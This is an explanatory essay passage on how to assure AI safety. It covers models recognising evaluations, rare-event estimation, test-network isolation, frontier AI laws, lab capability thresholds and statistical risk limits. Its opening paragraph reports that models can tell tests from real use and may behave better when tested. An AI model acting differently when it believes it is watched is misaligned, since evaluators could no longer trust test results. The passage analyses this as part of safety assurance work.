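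A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use. Given one of each, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, clean test runs provide evidence only about its behaviour in recognisable tests, however many are run.

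Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give every possible real input some probability, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic. If realistic inputs made up a millionth of that distribution, and the model misbehaved on one in a thousand of them, the overall rate would be one in a billion. Their methods can estimate probabilities that small, but so far only for single tokens from small models.

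### When the assumed isolation is false

A model can also wrongly treat a real environment as simulated. Suppose testers are measuring how well a model can break into computers. They tell it that the network is simulated, but a misconfiguration has connected the test machine to the internet. The model could then break into a real company's systems as part of the exercise.

A safety case for such a test would rely on isolation, since attacking a simulated company harms nobody. A proof based on the intended network would still be valid, but it would not apply if the actual network were not isolated. A coverage statement from earlier, properly isolated tests would not apply either, because harm to outsiders was impossible in every sampled run.

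"This machine has no route to the internet" is far easier to specify than "this model does no harm". A tool could check the machine's actual configuration against that specification before every test, and a tester could try to connect to an outside address. Because developers can often verify isolation directly, less of the safety claim has to rest on a probability about the model's behaviour. A check made before the test still wouldn't cover a fault that the model found or created during it.

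### What laws and laboratories require

None of the main laws on frontier AI appears to set a maximum probability of harm or require a proof. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. It defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident, and requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" without giving a probability. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and allows 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor can examine a developer's evidence and procedures but has no failure rate set by law to compare them with.

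The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show compliance with the AI Act, comes closer. Under it, they estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and decide in advance how much risk they will accept. But an estimate can be a word such as "moderate", and the developer proposes the limit, whereas Levy and Perl wanted a public authority to set it.

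Laboratories mostly use capability thresholds, which trigger stronger safeguards when a model can do something dangerous. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are an example. Dalrymple and colleagues compare them to the safety integrity levels in industrial standards, but Anthropic's levels lack the band of permitted failure rates that comes with each safety integrity level. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 frameworks also rely on capability thresholds. Google DeepMind's framework calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached a threshold. No laboratory appears to have committed to a maximum probability of catastrophe.

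In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that AGI should be illegal without provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds, just as companies may not sell drugs without them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could set a "risk curve" giving the permitted yearly frequency of accidents of each size.

Counting catastrophes could not show that a developer met a strict limit of this kind. A year without a catastrophe supports, at 95% confidence, only the claim that catastrophes happen at an average rate of no more than three a year. The rest of the evidence would have to come from a model of how catastrophes arise, and experts disagree about that model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore recommends using numerical risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on those capability thresholds until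 risk estimates become more reliable.

An authority could still set numerical limits on warning events that are frequent enough to measure, such as an agent reaching a system outside its permitted network. A developer whose complete logs of 30,000 independent runs contain no such event could claim, with 95% confidence, that it occurs in at most one in 10,000 runs. The claim would cover only that version of the model, on tasks drawn from the same distribution as those in the logged runs.
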